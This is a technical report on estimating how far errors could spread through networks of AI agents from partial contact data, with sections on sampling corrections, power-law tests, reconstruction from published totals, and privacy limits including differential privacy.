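In simulated random graphs of 1,000 nodes, with a 10% sample and a 10% chance of a link between any two nodes, the total error was 292 for division and 96 for a Bayesian estimate that used the right shape of distribution. With the wrong shape, the Bayesian estimate's error was also 292. Ganguly and Kolaczyk also sampled between 0.5% and 2% of a network of 31,248 online advertisements from research on human trafficking, where their best alternative to division reduced the error by less than 1%. Division is therefore good enough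 for ranking agents unless the analyst has reliable information about the distribution.

### Query the graph sparingly

An organisation that holds the complete graph may find it impractical to process. It can instead look up a small number of agents, chosen so that both ordinary agents and hubs are well represented.

SADDLES, the method of Eden and colleagues, estimates the low end of the degree distribution from a random sample of agents. For the high end, it picks one of these agents with probability proportional to its degree, then one of that agent's contacts at random. This finds hubs quickly, and weighting each contact by 1 divided by its degree removes the size bias. In the two-type population, hubs account for 73.5% of link ends, but weighting reduces their share to the correct 10%.

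Sampling links is a much better way to find a rare hub than sampling agents. In the population with one hub of 2,000 contacts, a sample of 40 random links has a 96% chance of including one of the hub's links, while a sample of 40 random agents has a 0.4% chance of including the hub.

Eden and colleagues report that their algorithm, SADDLES, estimates the whole degree distribution very accurately from at most 1% of the nodes of several large networks, including a social network with 3 million nodes and 117 million links. Earlier methods typically needed 10% to 30%. If an agent's degree isn't directly available, SADDLES estimates it by drawing the agent's contacts at random until one repeats, which takes about √k draws for an agent of degree k.

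Bishnu, Chanda and Mishra (2025), in *On Estimating Degree Distribution in Streaming and Query Models*, showed that such methods can work with roughly m/h queries, where m is the number of links and h is the largest number such that at least h nodes have degree h or more. They proved that no method can do substantially better in general, and that for some graphs any method must examine a large share of the nodes. Their algorithm also works in a single pass over a list of links, so a company could run it on a contact log without storing the whole graph.

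These methods require drawing agents at random and looking up the contacts of any agent reached. A provider could do both for the agents it hosts, but it couldn't follow links to agents on other providers' servers, so its estimate would describe only its own part of the graph.

### Test for a heavy tail

For a power law with exponent γ below 3, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows, and so does κ. This is why analysts want to know whether the tail follows a power law and, if so, what γ is. Drawing a straight line through the distribution on logarithmic axes is unreliable, as Eden and colleagues note. A better test has four steps:

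1. Choose a minimum degree k_min and find the γ that makes the degrees above it most probable. With n agents at or above k_min, a good approximation is γ ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln(k / (k_min − ½)).
2. Repeat this for every possible k_min, and keep the one with the smallest gap between the fitted and actual cumulative distributions.
3. Simulate many datasets from the fitted power law and fit each in the same way. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, reject the power law.
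4. Fit alternatives to the same agents and compare the likelihoods, meaning how probable each distribution makes the data.

Two particularly important alternatives are the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve, and the truncated power law, which falls off faster beyond a certain degree. Truncation is plausible for agents because products limit the number of subagents and operators limit spending. A truncated power law has an extra parameter, so it always fits at least as well as a plain one. The better fit is evidence of truncation only if the improvement is large enough to rule out chance.

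Telling a power law from a lognormal requires a wide range of degrees. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line and a lognormal is a curve, but the curve can be slight over a narrow range. For a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the apparent exponent γ rises by only 0.6 between degrees 10 and 100, but by 1.7 between 10 and 10,000. Covering the wider range takes a lot of data because, if γ is 2.5, only about one in 32,000 agents with degree 10 or more has a degree above 10,000.

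Thinning changes the shape of a power law, so when the data are partial, the analyst should apply the thinning formula to each candidate distribution before comparing it with the recorded degrees. This avoids inverting the matrix, but the analyst can choose only among the candidates they included.

### The dispute over scale-free networks

Network scientists disagree about how common power laws are. Broido and Clauset tested a large collection of networks and argued in 2019 that scale-free ones are rare. Voitalov and colleagues replied that the test was too strict, because well-known models of scale-free networks follow a power law only approximately, and only at high degrees. They count a network as scale-free if its degree distribution approaches a power law as the degree increases, and by this definition scale-free networks are much more common.

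The looser definition is more faithful to the theory but harder to test, because it concerns degrees beyond any in the data. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, shows that even the exponent can depend on small technical choices. Wang refitted the 3,440 degree sequences that Broido and Clauset had used. Many nodes often have exactly the threshold degree, and one common procedure can include only some of them in the fit. In 9.9% of the fits, changing how many of these nodes were included moved the exponent between the finite-variance and infinite-variance ranges. Switching between two standard fitting methods had the same effect in 10.6%.

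The choice of threshold can matter even more. For a co-authorship network of physicists, γ was 7.0 when the procedure could choose any threshold and 4.0 when Wang restricted the range. Wang also proved, for two standard network models, that the bias from automatic threshold selection shrinks no faster than the random error as the network grows. A larger sample therefore doesn't make the usual confidence interval reliable.

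For contact between agents, an estimate of κ, reported with the degrees of the largest hubs, is probably more useful than a test of whether the graph is scale-free, and it is easier to check. A lognormal degree distribution with a few very large hubs can be as dangerous as a power law, and every real graph has a finite κ.

### Choose an estimator

The right method depends mainly on how the data were collected. If none of the random designs below applies, collecting complete logs for a few hundred randomly chosen agents is usually a better use of effort than developing a more elaborate correction.

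| Data | What the analyst must know | Estimate of κ | Estimate of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contacts of random agents | That the choice was random | Calculate directly | Use the sample's own shares |
| Random links, or random agents and the links among them | Recording rate q | Divide by q | Smoothed inverse, ideally with q of 30% or more |
| The same, with q unknown | Number of agents that have contacts | Estimate q, then divide | Smoothed inverse, with less confidence |
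| Random messages | q and the messages on each link | Weight each link, and each pair of links, by its chance of appearing | Unreliable if agents used many links only once |
| Random agents and all their contacts, with complete logs | Share of agents chosen at the start | Weight each agent by its chance of inclusion | Same weights |
| Complete graph, too large to process | How to draw random agents and look up contacts | Calculate from the estimated distribution | Sparing queries |
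| Links with false matches | Error rates, or three independent records | Solve for the true averages | No simple correction |
| Crawls, capped logs, or one company's share of the graph | Why contacts are missing | No general correction | No general correction |

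## Draw what can be drawn from totals and summary statistics

The corrections in the previous section need at least a sample of links, but many data holders release none. They publish marginal totals, such as the download counts that Stein collected for 3,854 tool servers, or a few summary statistics. Totals alone barely constrain the contact graph, but one well-chosen extra number can be enough to calculate κ.

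### Totals do not fix the graph

Suppose four agents, A to D, each use two of four tool servers, and each server has two users. Two agents have a link if they share a server. At least two arrangements fit this description:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Server 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | A and D | A and B | B and C | C and D |
| Separate pairs | A and B | A and B | C and D | C and D |

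Every agent has degree 2 in the ring, where κ is 1, and degree 1 in the separate pairs, where κ is 0. An error that starts at A can eventually reach every agent in the ring but only B in the separate pairs. In both networks, every server has two users and every agent uses two servers, so the totals are identical. No method can recover the degrees from these totals, because both networks produce them.

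The gap widens in larger populations. Suppose 1,000 agents each use 10 of 1,000 servers, and each server has 10 users. If the agents form groups of ten, and each group shares its own ten servers, every agent has degree 9. If instead no two agents share more than one server, every agent has degree 90.

An analyst who also knows which servers a particular agent uses can bound that agent's degree. The degree is at least the number of other users of the agent's most popular server, and at most the sum of the other users of each of its servers. For an agent whose servers have 2,000, 500 and 40 users, the degree is between 1,999 and 2,537. These bounds require counts of distinct users, so download counts can't be used.

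### Bounds from the mean and the maximum

Suppose a data holder publishes the mean degree, μ, and the largest degree, K. No agent's k² can exceed Kk, so ⟨k²⟩ is at most μK. It is also at least μ², because a variance can't be negative. Dividing by μ and subtracting 1 gives

μ − 1 ≤ κ ≤ K − 1

κ is at the lower limit if all agents have the same degree, and at the upper limit if every agent has either K contacts or none. With a mean of 10 and a maximum of 1,000, κ could be anywhere from 9 to 999, so the chance of transmission needed for an error to keep spreading could be anywhere from 11% to 0.1%.

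The upper bound is much more useful when something limits the number of contacts. If a product allows each agent at most 25, κ can't exceed 24, whatever the distribution. But K has to be the true maximum, which may be higher than the largest degree in a partial record.

### Count the connected triples

A connected triple consists of an agent and two of its contacts. An agent with k contacts is at the centre of k(k − 1)/2 of them. If S is the total number of triples and L is the number of links, then

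κ = S / L

*Reproducing the first and second moments of empirical degree distributions* (Marzi, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent identity ⟨k²⟩ = 2(S + L)/N for a network of N nodes. Readers can therefore calculate κ exactly from two published numbers that reveal no individual link.

Both numbers seem to be available for the Pilot Protocol, the encrypted messaging network for agents, which is rare. Calin reports 1,567 links between different agents, "5,061 triangles and 13,168 open triples", and a transitivity (the share of connected triples whose two outer agents are also linked) of 0.384. The term "open triples" is ambiguous here, because it normally means triples whose outer agents are not linked.

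The most plausible reading is that 13,168 is the number of all connected triples and 5,061 is the number of closed ones. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.384, as reported. 5,061 is also divisible by three, as it should be, since every triangle contains three closed triples. The degrees add up to 3,134, twice the number of links, so

κ = 2 × 13,168 / 3,134 ≈ 8.4

Read literally, the paper describes 5,061 triangles, which contain 15,183 closed triples, and another 13,168 open triples. The total of 28,351 triples would give a κ of 18.1 but a transitivity of 0.54. Calin's other figures also rule out this reading. The ten largest degrees range from 39 to 19, and 66 agents have no links, so there could be at most about 25,100 triples, however the remaining links were distributed. A third reading, with 5,061 closed triples and 13,168 open ones, would give a κ of 11.6, which the degrees allow,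 but a transitivity of 0.28.

The same data show how much each extra statistic narrows the range:

| Published figures | Possible values of κ |
|---|---|
| Number of agents, number of links, largest degree | 4.0 to 38 |
| Also the number of agents without links | 4.6 to 32 |
| Also the ten largest degrees | 5.6 to 16 |
| Also the connected triples, on the most plausible reading | 8.4 |

Leaving the best-connected agent out of the averages lowers κ only to about 8, so the estimate doesn't depend on a single hub. Clustering matters more, because an agent reached by following a link has on average 8.4 other contacts, of which 3.2 are already linked to the agent at the other end and only 5.2 are new. Newman's threshold would therefore probably overstate how easily an error spreads.

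If a data holder publishes only L, a formula from interbank lending shouldn't be used to estimate S for agents unless someone has first checked it on a complete agent network. Marzi and colleagues found that S was close to 0.51 × L^1.58 in records of eMID, an electronic market for loans between banks, and they suggest that S can be deduced from L. For Pilot, this formula gives a κ of 36 and about 57,000 triples, more than twice the highest possible number.

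### Ask how many contacts belong to known groups

A company's logs may contain thousands of outside addresses without showing which belong to agents. But the company may recognise agents from a few groups, for instance because their operators publish the addresses. It can then count how many of an agent's contacts belong to each group. Such counts are called aggregated relational data. Researchers usually collect them in surveys, with questions such as "How many people named Christina do you know?"

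The network scale-up method uses the counts to estimate a degree. It assumes that a group's share of an agent's contacts equals the group's share of the population. Laga, Bao and Niu (2020), in *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method*, give the standard estimate:

estimated degree = N × (contacts in the known groups) / (total size of the known groups)

If an agent has 3 contacts among 1,500 known agents in a population of 50,000, its estimated degree is 50,000 × 3 / 1,500 = 100. Because this estimate is based on only three contacts, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 21 to 290. If the known groups covered 15,000 agents and included 30 of the agent's contacts, the estimate would still be 100, but the interval would narrow to about 70 to 130.

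The method relies on three assumptions, and Laga and colleagues review evidence that surveys often violate all of them:

- **Everyone is equally likely to know members of the group.** In fact, doctors are much more likely than other people to know doctors. Similarly, if 60 of an agent's 100 contacts are in-house and all the known groups are outside, the estimate will be around 40.
- **Respondents know which groups their contacts belong to.** In one study, HIV-positive people said that only 49% of their relatives knew their status. If a company's logs identify only half of the group members among an agent's contacts, the estimated degree will be half the true one.
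- **Respondents remember every contact.** People tend to overcount contacts in small groups and undercount them in large ones. Logs don't have this problem, but they may be incomplete or cover only a short period.

Respondents may also hide contacts that embarrass them, as companies might if the question concerned compromised agents.

The estimate is proportional to the population size, N, and nobody knows how many agents exist. The method is therefore best suited to a closed population, such as the agents on one platform.

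Under the method's assumptions, counting only contacts in known groups is a form of thinning, with q equal to the groups' share of the population (3% in the first example). As with other thinned data, the analyst should calculate κ from the raw counts and then divide the result by q.

Uneven mixing can badly distort this estimate of κ. *Bayesian Modeling for Aggregated Relational Data* (Ward, Smith and Zheng, 2025) describes a model in which the variance of the counts is ω times their mean, and ω is 1 when mixing is even. Suppose every agent has 100 contacts, so the true κ is 99, and the known group is 3% of the population. If ω is 2, the estimate of κ will be about 133, because the analyst mistakes uneven mixing for uneven degrees.

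The choice of groups affects ω. Ward and colleagues cite a survey in which the number of prisoners respondents knew varied far more than uniform mixing would predict, but the number of twins or people called Michael they knew did not. For agents, a group drawn from many companies and kinds of work is probably safer than the customers of one specialised product. Ward and colleagues also recommend checking whether the fitted model recovers the groups' known sizes.

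More elaborate models help only somewhat. In simulations with uneven mixing, *Estimating population size using the network scale up method* (2013) found that a model designed for uneven mixing estimated a group's size with an average error 12% lower than the basic method's.

The method was originally designed to estimate group sizes, and this could be useful for agents too. Suppose a sample of agents has 20,000 contacts in total, and 60 of these run a tampered add-on. In a population of 50,000, the estimate would be 150 affected agents. But *Error Bounds for the Network Scale-Up Method* (2024) shows that in the worst case the estimate can be wrong by a factor of √((n − 1)/2) in a network of n nodes, or about 158 here. The error is much smaller in random networks, including scale-free ones. But an add-on that spreads through contacts would violate the assumption of even mixing, so the random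 case may be too optimistic here.

### Fill in the table as evenly as possible

Bank regulators face a similar problem. They usually know how much each bank lends and borrows in total, but often not which banks it deals with. To simulate how one bank's failure could affect others, they have to estimate the individual loans.

The standard method, maximum entropy, spreads loans between banks as evenly as each bank's total lending and borrowing allow. If a bank could lend to itself, the estimated loan from bank i to bank j would be i's total lending times j's total borrowing, divided by the total lent by all banks. Excluding loans from a bank to itself requires a further adjustment. The method assumes as little as possible beyond the totals, but it produces a network in which almost every bank lends to almost every other.

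The same would happen with agents. Suppose two agents make ten calls each, and two tool servers receive ten calls each. Maximum entropy assigns five calls to every combination of agent and server, so the agents appear to share both servers. But each agent might have used a different server for all ten calls, in which case they have no link.

Anand, Craig and von Peter (2014), in *Filling in the Blanks*, tested maximum entropy on 1,779 German banks whose loans to each other were on record. They compared it with their own minimum-density method, which uses as few links as it can:

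| | True network | Maximum entropy | Minimum density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible links | 0.59% | 92.8% | 0.11% |
| Mean degree | 10.5 | 1,649 | 1.9 |
| Median degree | 6 | 1,710 | 1 |

When the researchers simulated bank failures, maximum entropy understated contagion because it divided each bank's lending into many small loans, so one failure did little damage to any lender. Minimum density usually overstated contagion. The researchers therefore recommend using both methods to get a range of estimates.

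This range doesn't apply to agents if every contact is equally likely to pass on an error. Spread then depends on the number of links rather than their size, and maximum entropy would greatly overstate the spread. A mean degree of 1,649 implies a κ of at least 1,648. The banking result is a better guide if the chance of transmission rises with the number of messages or calls.

In a larger comparison, *The missing links*, Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues (2017) also found that the best method depends on the purpose. They tested seven methods on the totals from 25 financial networks. Minimum density was usually best at reproducing which links existed, while methods that spread exposures evenly were usually best at reproducing the sizes of those links. The share of possible links that actually existed ranged from 0.4% to 98% across the networks, so an analyst with only totals has little basis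 for choosing between a sparse and a dense reconstruction.

### Add the number of links

Publishing the number of links as well improves these reconstructions considerably. In *Beyond node strengths*, Cirulli, Buffa and colleagues (2026) compared three models on 46 networks that connect two kinds of node, such as countries and the products they export. Agents and tool servers also form such a network. The first model used only each node's total, the second added the number of links, and the third added every node's degree.

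The second model was best for 32 networks and the third for 14, by a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The model that used only totals was never best. Many of the networks were the same system observed in different years, so this is weaker evidence than 46 independent tests would be. The second model was less accurate than the third about individual links. The share of its predicted links that existed was typically about 15 percentage points lower.

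A common way to use the number of links is to set the probability of a link between nodes i and j to

p_ij = z s_i s_j / (1 + z s_i s_j)

where s_i is node i's total activity and the analyst chooses z to give the right expected number of links. On the eMID data, Marzi and colleagues found that this model could make the variance of the degrees either too high or too low. Adding the number of connected triples corrected it, as expected, since S and L together determine ⟨k²⟩.

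The formula derives an agent's degree from its activity, which can be a poor guide. In *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2025) argue that using one quantity for both activity and degree often makes the tail of the reconstructed degree distribution too light. Their method has a separate parameter for how quickly a firm's number of links grows with its size.

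They used it to reconstruct Japan's network of about 3.5 million firms from firm sizes and trade between sectors. The tail of the reconstructed customer counts had an exponent γ (defined in the previous section) between 2.2 and 2.5, compared with about 2.3 in the real network. This is a close match, but the trade totals don't determine the extra parameter. An analyst would need other evidence to set it for agents, and no complete agent network is available for comparison.

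Even a good reconstruction is more reliable for the whole network than for its members. *Systemic risk in interbank networks* (2021) found that estimates from balance sheets usually matched the overall level of risk, except in turbulent periods such as the aftermath of the Lehman Brothers collapse. But individual banks were typically more or less risky than their balance sheets suggested. A reconstructed contact graph might therefore help estimate κ, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which agents to inspect.

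*Critical density for network reconstruction* (2023) shows that below a certain density, typical reconstructed networks no longer match the totals they were built from. An analyst should check for this mismatch before running a simulation on the reconstructed networks, especially since agent networks may be sparse. Pilot's network, for example, has 0.8% of its possible links.

### What data holders should publish

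A data holder can make κ computable without releasing any links. It needs each agent's degree, which it can add up internally, and should publish:

- the number of agents, including those with no contacts
- the number of links, L
- the number of connected triples, S = Σ k(k − 1)/2, summed over all agents
- the largest few degrees
- the definition of a contact, the time window, and the share of contacts recorded

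The largest degrees show how much κ depends on a few hubs. If contacts are missing at random, others can use the share of contacts recorded to correct S/L.

For directed contacts, the holder should replace S with Σ k_in k_out, the sum over all agents of each agent's incoming links times its outgoing links. Dividing this sum by L gives the directed counterpart of κ.

For tool servers, the holder should publish the number of distinct agent–server pairs, E, the sum Σ m(m − 1) over agents, and the sum Σ d(d − 1) over servers, where m is the number of servers an agent uses and d is the number of agents that use a server. Dividing each sum by E and multiplying the results gives the average number of further agents reached through one more server, if agents and servers are paired at random given these counts. In the four-agent example this gives 1, which is right for the ring but not for the separate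 pairs. Counts for the agent-to-agent graph would distinguish the two cases.

Several holders can't get a correct total by adding up their triples if the same agents appear in more than one dataset. An agent with five contacts in one company's dataset and five different ones in another's contributes 10 triples to each, or 20 in total, but it would contribute 45 if all ten contacts were in one dataset. The holders would have to combine that agent's contacts before counting.

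## Stay within privacy limits when collecting and releasing contact data

A data holder may not be allowed to keep the records it needs to calculate the totals needed to compute κ. Releasing those totals also carries a privacy risk, because readers can sometimes use them to identify a particular agent or its owner, even though they include no agent names.

### What a link reveals

A link between two agents can be sensitive even if nobody knows what they wrote. If a manufacturer's purchasing agent starts writing to a new supplier's sales agent, a competitor who sees the link may learn of the deal before either company announces it. Links to a commercial tool server can reveal who its publisher's customers are. If an assistant works for one person, its contact with a clinic, a lawyer or a recruiter may reveal something private about that person.

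Replacing names with random numbers gives little protection. In *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009) tried to identify people in an anonymised Twitter graph of 224,000 accounts by comparing only its links with those in a graph of 3.3 million accounts on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. They started from 150 pairs of accounts that they already knew belonged to the same people.

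For each unmatched account in one graph, their algorithm searched the other graph for the account whose neighbours best corresponded to the first account's already matched neighbours. It accepted the best candidate only if that candidate clearly beat the runner-up and matching it back to the first graph returned the original account. The algorithm then used each new match to find more.

The researchers checked the results against about 27,000 people they could recognise on both sites by name or username. The algorithm identified 30.8% correctly, even though less than 15% of these people's relationships overlapped between the sites. It got 12.1% wrong and left 57% unmatched. These percentages give more weight to well-connected people, so they don't measure the share of typical users at risk. Someone could de-anonymise an agent graph in the same way by comparing it with public replies or published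 lists of business partners.

Narayanan and Shmatikov also describe an attack by Backstrom and colleagues that needs no second graph. Before a release, the attacker creates a few accounts, links them to each other in an unusual pattern, and links them to the targets. The attacker then finds the pattern in the released graph and uses it to identify the targets. Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that such accounts are easy to detect because real users rarely link back to them. Agents that answer every message would link back, so planted agents may be harder to detect.

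*Blind De-anonymization Attacks using Social Networks* (2018) later matched accounts without starting pairs and reported up to ten times the accuracy of earlier attacks. Removing names is therefore not enough to make a contact graph safe to publish.

### Contracts decide what a provider can keep

Model providers often delete the records needed to build a contact graph. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions such as enforcing its usage policy. Other customers have zero-retention agreements. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it won't retain prompts or responses after processing a request.

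Matching text between two accounts requires a stored record from both. If 60% of a provider's agents run under terms that allow storage, and agents choose their contacts without regard to those terms, the provider can match only 36% of the links between them. A 30-day storage limit also restricts matching to the last 30 days of text. A provider could keep a running list of links after deleting the text, but some contracts may forbid that too, because the list is derived from customers' content.

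Data retention terms have changed quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a 30-day minimum retention period for its most capable models, because some misuse is visible only across many sessions and accounts. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company backed away from this requirement in September after businesses objected. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the default for these models, but offers eligible customers zero retention for a limited time.

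The planned replacement lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search it for misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the system sends any warnings directly to the customer. An outside researcher might then need permission from every customer instead of from one provider.

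A provider may still keep some records under a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements, and Willing advises buyers to ask whether the provider also keeps metadata and telemetry. A list of which accounts called which tool servers would be enough to count each server's customers, even without any text.

Researchers may also need to check which company to ask. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that Amazon, not Anthropic, is the data processor for Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service.

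### Data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations collect personal data only for specified purposes and keep only what those purposes require. It does not cover anonymous data. A link between two companies' invoicing agents may not be personal data, but the contacts of someone's personal-assistant agent probably are.

EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of European data-protection authorities, sets out three tests:

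- **No record isolation.** No combination of values is unique to one person.
- **No linkage.** Nobody can match the data to information about the same person elsewhere.
- **No inference.** The data support no specific and meaningful conclusion about a person.

Data that pass all three tests are anonymous, while data that fail any of them need further analysis. A contact graph is likely to fail the first two, since a hub's degree is often unique and the Twitter experiment was a linkage attack. Even a bare list of degrees could fail the first test. The EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if everyone in it is protected, so one identifiable hub can bring the whole dataset under the GDPR.

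Anonymising personal data itself requires a legal basis. The EDPB presumes that the original basis covers anonymisation that is part of the same activity and has the same purpose. A provider that stored messages to detect fraud would probably need a separate justification for turning them into a contact graph. These rules may change because the draft was open for consultation until 30 October and, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz, separate EU negotiations also concern the definition of personal data.

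A company can fairly easily keep less data by matching reads to writes, adding up each agent's degree, and then deleting the text, times and links. It can still calculate κ from the degrees, but it can no longer investigate errors in the matching.

### What encryption leaves visible

Encrypting messages does not necessarily hide who contacts whom. Calin used the registry of the encrypted Pilot Protocol network to publish the addresses of the ten best-connected agents, along with the skills that most of them advertised. Calin considers this information public within the network but acknowledges that metadata can be sensitive.

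An observer of the network traffic could also see each packet's source, destination, size and timing. That is enough to count actual contacts, but not to tell whether a message contained a malicious instruction or a greeting.

### Minimum group sizes remove the hubs

Some analysis tools release a result only if it covers enough people. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, uses language models to sort conversations into clusters and describe each one. It discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations (*Clio*, 2024). In its study of agents, Anthropic similarly excluded clusters with too few tool calls or customers.

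Following a privacy test, Anthropic plans to raise these minimums "substantially." It gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users in the results of its 2026 pilot with outside researchers. The specialists identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The higher minimums are meant to allow such a link only for a tool in extremely wide use, but they would also make it harder to learn which tool servers are hubs.

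Suppressing small groups does most damage at the tail of the degree distribution. Suppose 995 of 1,000 agents have degree 4 and the other five have degree 400:

κ = (995 × 4 × 3 + 5 × 400 × 399) / (995 × 4 + 5 × 400) ≈ 135

If the data holder hides every degree that fewer than ten agents have, only the 995 ordinary agents remain in the data. κ then appears to be 3, which would suggest that an error needs a 33% chance of passing at each contact to keep spreading. The actual threshold is about 0.7%.

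Suppression may not even hide the hubs. If the holder also publishes the total numbers of agents and links (1,000 and 2,990), a reader can subtract the ordinary agents and their contacts to find that the five hidden agents average 400 contacts each, and then calculate that κ is between 135 and about 335. Anthropic acknowledges that readers can sometimes recover suppressed counts by elimination, and treats this as a privacy harm only if it exposes something about an identifiable person or group.

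A minimum group size doesn't prevent a published figure from mostly describing a few agents. κ for all 1,000 agents would easily meet a minimum of ten, but the five hubs account for 98.5% of the connected triples it is based on, so it mostly describes those five.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that tools like Clio can leak private details despite several layers of protection, including minimum cluster sizes. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but too difficult to be worthwhile. Annamalai and colleagues argue that such tools need formal guarantees instead.

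### Differential privacy for one link

Differential privacy provides such a guarantee by adding random noise to published results. A method A has this property if, for any two datasets G and G′ that differ in one protected item, and any set of possible results R,

Pr[A(G) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(G′) ∈ R]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, including the item makes any result at most 2.7 times as likely. In a graph, the protected item can be one link or one agent with all its links. *Efficient Lipschitz Extensions for High-Dimensional Graph Statistics and Node Private Degree Distributions* (2015) calls these edge privacy and node privacy. The paper notes that several private releases from the same data remain private together, but with weaker protection.

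The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, Δ, the most that one protected item can change the result. A standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 × Δ / ε.

A degree histogram counts the agents that have each degree. Removing one link lowers two agents' degrees by one, so each agent moves to the next lower bar, and the counts change by at most 4 in total. *Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis* (2020) gives the same limit. With ε = 1, the noise in each bar has a standard deviation of about 5.7, which barely affects the bar with 995 agents.

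But the noise is as large as the bar with five hubs and also creates false counts at degrees that no agent has. A false agent with degree 900 adds far more to κ than a real one with degree 4. In the example, κ calculated directly from the noisy histogram would be meaningless, because the noise in the sum of k(k − 1) is about 100 times the true value.

Some of this noise can be removed. *PrivGraph* (2023) cites a method by Hay and colleagues that uses constrained inference, which adjusts noisy results to satisfy known rules. One such rule is that degrees sorted from lowest to highest must never decrease.

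If only κ is needed, adding noise to the number of links, L, and the number of connected triples, S, gives a more accurate estimate. Adding or removing one link among 1,000 agents changes L by 1 and S by at most 1,996. If each number gets half of the privacy budget (ε = 0.5), the estimate of κ is 135 with a standard deviation of about 2. κ can therefore be estimated well while protecting individual links, even when a few hubs determine its value.

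### Differential privacy for one agent

Link-level protection may not be enough for an agent's owner. If an agent has 400 links, hiding any one of them doesn't hide that it is a hub. Node privacy does hide this, but an agent may have contact with everyone, so removing it can change every other agent's degree. *Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis* concludes that this makes an ordinary noisy degree histogram infeasible, because the histogram's sensitivity increases without limit as the network grows.

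κ has the same problem. If 1,000 agents have no contacts, κ is 0. Adding one agent that has contact with all of them raises κ to 499.5, and the noise would have to be large enough to conceal that jump.

The usual solution is to cap the degrees. If no agent has more than D contacts, removing one changes the histogram by at most 2D + 1. A lower cap reduces the noise but cuts off the hubs. The table shows this for the example, with ε = 1 and assuming that the cap shortens only the hubs' lists:

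| Cap on degree | Standard deviation of noise in each bar | κ before noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 143 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 284 | 14 |
| 400 | 1,133 | 135 |

With a cap of 10, the error in κ is almost as large as after suppression. With a cap of 400, the noise in each bar is larger than the whole population. No cap works well for 1,000 agents. A larger population helps because the noise depends on the cap, not the number of agents.

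More advanced methods lose less information. *Efficient Lipschitz Extensions* replaces a simple cap with a function that gives the exact answer for graphs below the cap and changes only gradually above it. *Local Node Differential Privacy* (2026) proves that agents can add the noise themselves, without trusting anyone with the whole graph. It estimates a slightly blurred version of the degree distribution, and for some problems it is as accurate as methods that rely on a trusted server. However, both results concern the distribution, where five hubs make up only 0.5% of agents, so an estimate can be very accurate by that standard and still give the wrong κ.

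Tool servers are a much easier case. If each agent uses at most 20 servers, removing one agent changes the user counts by at most 20 in total, however popular the servers are. With ε = 1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 28, which hardly matters for a server with 10,000 users. A provider could therefore publish accurate user counts for popular servers while protecting every agent. It would have to leave out the names of rarely used servers, because a name alone can identify a customer.

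A histogram of how many servers each agent uses needs even less noise, because removing an agent lowers just one bar by one. *Detecting Anomalous LAN Activities under Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same point about users on a local network.

All these figures are for protecting a single agent. Giving the same protection to an operator with 100 agents would require up to 100 times as much noise, so choosing whether a node represents an agent or an operator affects privacy as well as the shape of the graph.

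### Studies of AI use with formal guarantees

Researchers have begun to apply differential privacy to records of AI use, though not to contacts between agents. *Urania* (2025) describes a tool that groups chatbot conversations and summarises each group with a formal privacy guarantee. Its developers point out that Clio's protection is hard to state formally because it depends on how well a language model removes private details.

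*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) uses Urania to study how people generate and edit images. Urania has a model answer multiple-choice questions about each conversation and adds noise to the total for each answer before publishing it. In earlier tests, an attack that tried to determine whether a given conversation was in the data revealed little. Evaluators in those tests preferred some of Urania's summaries to ones made without privacy protection.

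*SHIP* (2026) arranges its findings in a hierarchy and releases them under differential privacy. Its experiments used public and synthetic data, so they don't show how well the method would work on a provider's private records.

The multiple-choice approach could be adapted to ask how many other agents a session had contact with, but Urania protects one conversation at a time. A hub may take part in thousands of conversations, so its owner would have much weaker protection than the stated ε suggests. The session at the other end of a link would also still contain evidence of the contact.

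### Ways to release less

Instead of publishing a graph or a histogram, a data holder can release a single number or let others ask questions of the data. There are at least four options:

| Route | Who handles the raw records | What others receive | Effect on hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy κ | The data holder | One number | Included if the noise protects single links |
| Queries inside a provider | The provider | Totals for large enough groups | Usually removed |
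| Joint computation | Each holder, for its own records | Combined totals | Included, with the same noise problem |
| Vetted access | Selected researchers | Reviewed findings | Visible to the researchers |

A noisy κ is probably the best starting point, because it takes little work to calculate and reveals little. Its main weakness is that outsiders can't check the definition of a contact or the code used to calculate it. A data holder should avoid releasing a new value every day, because each release uses up more of the privacy budget.

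Anthropic's pilot is one example of running outside researchers' queries inside a provider. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received only totals and cluster descriptions. They were also able to request measures that need no model, such as the number of human messages. The same feature could count a session's subagents.

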